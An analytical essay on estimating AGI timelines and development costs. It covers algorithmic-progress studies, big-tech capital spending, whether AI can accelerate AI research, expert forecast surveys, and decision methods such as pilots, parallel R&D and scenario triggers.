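Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They estimated how much extra computation contributes by comparing models of different sizes trained the same way. By their estimate, better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year without any growth in computation, just over half of the total.

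The computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability fell about sixfold a year, but estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mainly because only three families of models had suitable data. "Algorithms" here also includes everything that computation doesn't explain, such as better training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, much of it came from collecting and filtering text, which companies already know how to pay for.

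In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual ideas behind the gains. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the models needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation, and combining them saved less than multiplying the separate savings would suggest.

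The exceptions were improvements that become more valuable at larger scales. At one level of performance, a transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced. At a more demanding level it was 29 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the computing budgets of 2023:

| Source of improvement | Reduction in computation at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
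| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352-fold |
| Training on more data relative to the model's size | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | About 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the total, which supports the view that progress depends on a few big ideas. But the result is extrapolated a long way, from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and covers only the period before reasoning models. An earlier estimate of the total gain was 22,000-fold, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

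The transformer also shows that it can be hard to separate a need for new ideas from a need for more money. By this estimate, a training run that cost $10 million with a transformer would have cost about $3.5 billion with an LSTM. The transformer therefore wasn't a conceptual advance in the sense used here, because enough money could have replaced it, though hardly anyone would have paid that much. Money might also be able to replace some of the ideas that AGI is said to lack, but at a prohibitive cost.

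Rates of algorithmic progress are also easy to misread, because they can rise with scale alone, without new ideas. Suppose developers keep building larger models with the best design of 2023. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the advantage of transformers grows with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63% would be predicting a stream of new ideas, even though the design has stayed the same. This part of algorithmic progress would stop if computing budgets stopped growing.

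### Why spending isn't an estimate

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Most of the increase is for AI, but the total is a poor guide to development cost.

As an estimate of what AGI will cost, the four companies' budgets are too high in that they include buildings and chips that will last for years and also serve customers. They are too low in that they leave out researchers' salaries and all other companies' spending. More importantly, the budgets reflect what the companies can finance and expect to earn back, so they could have approved the same amounts whether AGI needed another $1 trillion or another $100 trillion.

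The same is true of the largest figure linked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He reportedly proposed spending $7 trillion over many years on 36 chip factories and additional data centres. An OpenAI spokesman denied that the company had immediate plans to invest several trillion dollars. Even if the report was accurate, $7 trillion was the price of these facilities, and Altman wasn't claiming that AGI would need all of them.

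### Can AI research supply the missing ideas?

If AI systems can do AI research, a company might be able to buy ideas by paying for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, but each round also makes the next improvement harder to find. In simplified form, their condition is

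$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times r \times 6.5 > 1$$

*g*<sub>A</sub> is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and *g*<sub>R</sub> is the growth rate of research effort, so their ratio measures how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. *r* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' measure. The 6.5 means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

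Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the ratio 1. Each point on the index must then raise research effort by at least 15%. To estimate the actual increase, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so the increase is about 9% a point, below the required 15%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

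The assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters just as much. If research effort still triples each year, the required gain changes like this:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold, as Ho and colleagues estimate | 9% |
| 10-fold, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite | 7% |

With a sixfold improvement the answer is too close to call, and with a tenfold one the acceleration would already have begun. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it didn't give the starting share. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the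 second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though that doesn't measure how many discoveries they made.

Even if AI does speed up AI research, it might not supply a conceptual advance. Suppose that training a model has two stages of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that stage a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half, and further improvements to it save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it takes few resources to check results, which favours refining known methods over inventing new designs.

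AI research differs from mathematics mainly in how ideas are checked. A computer can verify a formal proof, but the only sure way to learn whether a new design works at large scale is to train a large model. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a good idea can look much less valuable in small tests than it really is. If one proposed design in a thousand works and each test costs $10 million, finding a working design costs $10 billion on average, even if AI systems generate the proposals for free. If AI can choose candidates well enough that one in a hundred works, the average cost falls to $1 billion. Anthropic has reported some progress on this kind of judgement. In its own comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

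Running more copies of the same system may not help much. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents solve many problems faster but add much less to a system's ability to solve harder ones. He leaves open whether large groups of agents can produce conceptual breakthroughs. OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, may be evidence against his argument, since many people attribute it to a large group of agents.

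So using AI to do research makes each attempt at a discovery cheaper and faster, but the number of attempts needed is still unknown. It narrows the range of possible dates, because a search that would take people a century might take machines a few years if they can do the same work. Forecasters disagree about how soon machines will be able to do it. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 survey, experts gave a median chance of only 20% to a weaker sign of acceleration, a tripling by 2029 in the growth rate of effective computation.

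### Does this explain why forecasts differ?

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among forecasters with strong records. Its definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely, so the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

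In September 2026, the research group AI Impacts published the next round of Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. The answers date from December 2024, before most of the progress described here, and probably underrepresent researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less.

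The dispute over missing ideas can't explain that 56-year gap, because the same survey produced both dates.

It may not explain much of the disagreement between individuals either. In the Cybernews poll, 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% said it needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% gave both answers. Presumably most of them expect the breakthrough soon.

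The number of missing ideas probably matters more than whether any are missing. At Redwood Research's rate of one trend-breaking advance per decade, the median wait is about seven years for one advance and 27 years for three. Adding those waits to a forecast of 2030 would move it to about 2037 or 2057. A poll that asks only whether a breakthrough is needed groups forecasters who think one advance is missing with those who think three are.

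## What can an order-of-magnitude estimate decide?

Forecasts that differ by decades can still lead to the same decision. In 2008, Goertzel thought his design might produce human-level AGI in three to ten years if he had enough money. He wrote that if his estimate was wrong by a factor of five, he would still consider the work about equally worthwhile, so he would have made the same choice whether it took five years or 25. An error of a factor of ten would make him seriously consider switching to brain scanning, quantum computers or a completely different AGI design.

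### When a rough estimate is precise enough

Goertzel's remark suggests that an estimate is precise enough for a decision if every value in its range leads to the same choice. To check this, a planner can work out the cost or date at which the choice would change and see whether that value falls inside the range.

Suppose a funder has $1 billion and an estimate that developing AGI will cost between $10 billion and $10 trillion. Although the top of that range is a thousand times the bottom, the estimate is enough to rule out paying for the whole project alone, because the funder can't afford even the lowest figure. It doesn't settle whether to contribute to a larger project, since $1 billion could be anywhere from a tenth to a ten-thousandth of the total. The estimate is also nearly useless to a government that could raise $300 billion, because that amount is close to the middle of the range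 on a logarithmic scale.

The test ignores values outside the range. If $10 billion to $10 trillion is a 90% range and the funder's uncertainty is lognormal, there is about a 0.3% chance that AGI costs less than $1 billion. A chance that small usually doesn't matter, but if the funder values AGI at $1 trillion, it has an expected value of $3 billion, three times the $1 billion budget. Nobody can check the shape of the distribution that far out, so there is reason to doubt a plan that depends on it.

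### Paying to find out the cost

A rough estimate can also show whether to pay for a better one. Suppose success is worth $3 billion, and the full cost is $1 billion with probability 0.2 and $10 billion otherwise. A funder who commits at once to finishing the project loses $5.2 billion on average:

$$3 - (0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 10) = -5.2$$

Now suppose a $100 million pilot project would reveal the full cost, after which the funder could continue or stop. The funder would continue only in the cheap case, and would gain $0.3 billion on average:

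$$0.2 \times (3 - 1) - 0.1 = 0.3$$

Most of the improvement comes from being able to stop. A funder who skipped the pilot, spent $1 billion and stopped if the project wasn't finished would lose only $0.4 billion on average. Learning the cost early accounts for the remaining $0.7 billion of the improvement.

Some of the inputs can be very rough. The pilot is worth paying for if the chance of the cheap case is above 5%, so the funder's estimate of 20% could be almost four times too high and the pilot would still be worth it. The expensive case could cost $10 trillion, or have an infinite expected cost, and the funder would still stop at the same point.

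The value of success matters more. The pilot is the best choice only if success is worth between $1.5 billion and about $9.9 billion. The funder should do nothing if success is worth less than that, and commit at once if it is worth more, because avoiding the expensive case would then save less than the pilot costs. A funder who values AGI in the trillions of dollars would therefore gain nothing from learning whether it costs $1 billion or $10 billion.

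The example also assumes that the pilot's result is always correct. Suppose instead that it is correct 90% of the time and that the funder must then either stop or commit to finishing. Following the result then loses $0.3 billion on average, because some projects that look cheap will cost $10 billion. The pilot would have to be correct more than 95% of the time to be worthwhile. If the funder can still give up after spending $1 billion, a pilot that is correct 90% of the time gains $0.18 billion.

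A pilot for AGI is unlikely to be that reliable if a conceptual advance is missing. Goertzel wanted a decade of funding to test his design, which would in effect have been a pilot. If the design had failed, a funder would have learned very little about what other designs would cost.

### Trying several approaches at once

One way to avoid depending on a single design is to test several. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended this to the US Air Force when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Lenfle (2011) reports in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that Nelson considered first estimates "notoriously unreliable", so he advised starting several projects and dropping some as the estimates improved.

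*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) explains and criticises a worked example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. In the example, an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and test flights then show whether the design is good or bad. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, while a bad one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good.

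| Prototypes | Average cost | Average time | Total if each month costs another $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

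A second prototype helps only if the first design is bad and the second is good, which has a 24% chance. In that case it saves $50 million in development, so the average saving is $12 million, more than the prototype costs. The air force would make the same choice for any development saving above $42 million, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate of that saving or to know which design is better.

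Scherer criticizes Nelson for leaving out the option in the last row, in which the air force tests one design at a time and stops when it finds a good one. This is cheaper but slower than testing several at once. It is the best option in the table if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million, but testing designs together is better if delay costs more.

The atomic bomb project shows why backing only the favourite method is risky. American officials initially supported five ways of producing the bomb's material, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods changed several times. Separating uranium in centrifuges was among the favourites in December 1941, but officials had cancelled the centrifuge plant by November 1942.

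The Manhattan Project's planners at least had a list of methods. Lenfle points out that theories of parallel research usually assume that the options exist at the start, whereas the project's managers also combined methods and added new ones along the way. He notes that Nelson recommended more background research before development if time wasn't important. For someone who thinks AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, that is better advice than developing several approaches in parallel, because building three prototypes won't help if all three lack the idea.

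A rough estimate may not determine how many approaches to fund. Suppose a planner wants a 95% chance that at least one of several independent approaches works. They need five if each has a 50% chance, 59 if each has a 5% chance, and 598 if each has a 0.5% chance. But they don't have to start with all of them. In a model by Scherer with a 5% chance per project and the same 95% target, the cheapest schedule over six periods starts with six projects, then adds 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in successive periods if none has succeeded yet.

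If the first six projects all fail, the planner can nearly rule out the 50% estimate, under which this would happen only 1.6% of the time. The planner learns much less about the 5% and 0.5% estimates, under which six failures would happen 74% and 97% of the time, respectively.

### Choosing research by the time available

People who want to make AGI safe must also decide which research to start now. In 2011, Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed this with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Their published conversation and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) are about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

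Tallinn wanted the institute to build tools for making AGI safer. Karnofsky thought this was like "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn replied that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, so he felt like someone with a terminal disease looking for a cure. Even if it was too early to build the tools, he thought doing nothing would be much worse.

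Tallinn's reply is a good reason to accept a low chance of success, but a weaker reason to fund a particular project, because the money could also go to other safety work or other problems. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and worried that people might do harm by acting on a mistaken picture of the danger.

Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades, and Karnofsky said this didn't sound unreasonable and wasn't a key point of disagreement. He had used "far" in the future to mean far in technology rather than in years. He expected people to build powerful specialised AI systems before AGI, and thought those systems could quickly redo or replace the institute's work. Tallinn agreed this was possible but wanted a plausible account of how it would happen.

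A simple example shows why a better date wouldn't have settled the argument. Suppose a quick safety project will be ready in three years and a slow one in 20. If each is ready before AGI, the slow project does three times as much good. There is also a chance *s* that better tools would make the slow project unnecessary. If AGI takes more than three years, the slow project is the better choice when the chance that AGI takes more than 20 years is above

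$$\frac{1}{3(1-s)}$$

If *s* is zero, that threshold is one in three, so forecasters who say 50% and 90% would choose the same project. If *s* is a half, the threshold is two in three, and they would choose differently. If *s* is two-thirds or more, the quick project is better whatever the date. At Tallinn's figure of 10% within two decades, the slow project is better only if *s* is below about 63%. Two people who accept the same forecast can therefore make opposite choices if they disagree about *s*.

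The conversation took place in 2011, a year before AlexNet, so a tool designed then for one kind of AI might well have been designed for the wrong kind. This supports Karnofsky's objection to early tools, but it is a weaker argument against drawing attention to the problem, which Tallinn considered the institute's most important contribution up to then.

### Scenarios and triggers

Goertzel's rule is hard to apply because it would take at least 30 years to discover that an estimate of three to ten years was wrong by a factor of ten. Planners need earlier signs that they should change course. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios and choosing in advance which developments should prompt a reassessment. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

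Their two example triggers are AI that can complete software engineering projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either should make planners revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. The second would need an agreed way to measure AI's share of the research.

Sarma and colleagues also separate policies that are useful on any timeline from those that are useful only on some. Hiring technical experts and learning to evaluate AI systems is useful to governments whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI may come soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes there will be time to react. They think it matters little in practice whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That may be true for a government hiring experts, but the difference matters to a researcher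 choosing between a two-year project and a four-year one.

They warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a particular policy, because it is hard to know in advance what a capability will mean or which response will suit it. Leaving out trip wires makes their plan more flexible, but it also lets officials explain away an inconvenient sign. One compromise is to commit in advance to a review within a set time after the trigger, but not to its outcome.

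A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. If a safety programme takes four years to set up and the trigger comes two years before AGI, the programme will be ready two years after AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues accept that under the shortest timelines, waiting for evidence may be unrealistic. They recommend starting some preparations immediately but note that planners can use the risk of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending.

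Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, and researchers directed, checked and revised it. Its summaries of other people's work are therefore worth checking against the originals, but readers can judge its planning advice for themselves.

### How rough numbers can mislead

The most common worry about these methods is false precision. Karnofsky told Tallinn that putting a number on a probability he had little sense of could make his meaning less clear. A funder who reads that the pilot has an expected gain of $0.3 billion may forget that the 20% used to calculate it was a guess. It is safer to report that the pilot is worth paying for if the chance of the cheap case is above 5%, because this gives people a useful threshold to debate without claiming to know the odds. But the 5% also depends on a guess about the value of success.

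Rough numbers can also mislead through anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they hear. Suppose the first estimate is $100 billion and a better one is $1 trillion, but people move only halfway on a logarithmic scale, to about $316 billion. This error wouldn't change the choice of a funder with $1 billion, who can't afford the project at any of these costs, but a government with $500 billion would wrongly conclude that it could. Planners can reduce this risk by working out the cost at which their choice would change before they look at any estimate, and by asking several people for estimates separately.

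Many estimates, like Goertzel's, come from people seeking funding. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract investment and talent, which may speed up development. They recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. When no independent estimate is available, a funder can ask how biased the existing one would have to be to change the decision. If a project's supporters say it will cost $20 million and the funder is willing to pay up to $200 million, the decision would change only if the true cost were more than ten times the estimate.

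That margin is larger than the average error for weapons that required large advances, but smaller than the worst one. It also protects only against underestimating the cost. If the project lacks a necessary idea, the full $200 million may not be enough to finish it.

Finally, the range may be too wide to show which option is better. Suppose forecasts of the chance of AGI by 2035 run from 5% to 60%, and a $10 billion programme would prevent $100 billion of damage if AGI arrives by then but would otherwise be useless. The programme is worth funding only if the chance is above 10%, and the forecasts fall on both sides of that threshold. But the planner may be able to divide the programme. If the first $1 billion would prevent $30 billion of the damage, that part is worth funding at any chance above about 3%, which every forecast exceeds. The other $9 billion would prevent the remaining $70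 billion, so it is worth spending only if the chance is above about 13%. The planner can therefore fund the first part now and wait for better evidence before deciding on the rest.
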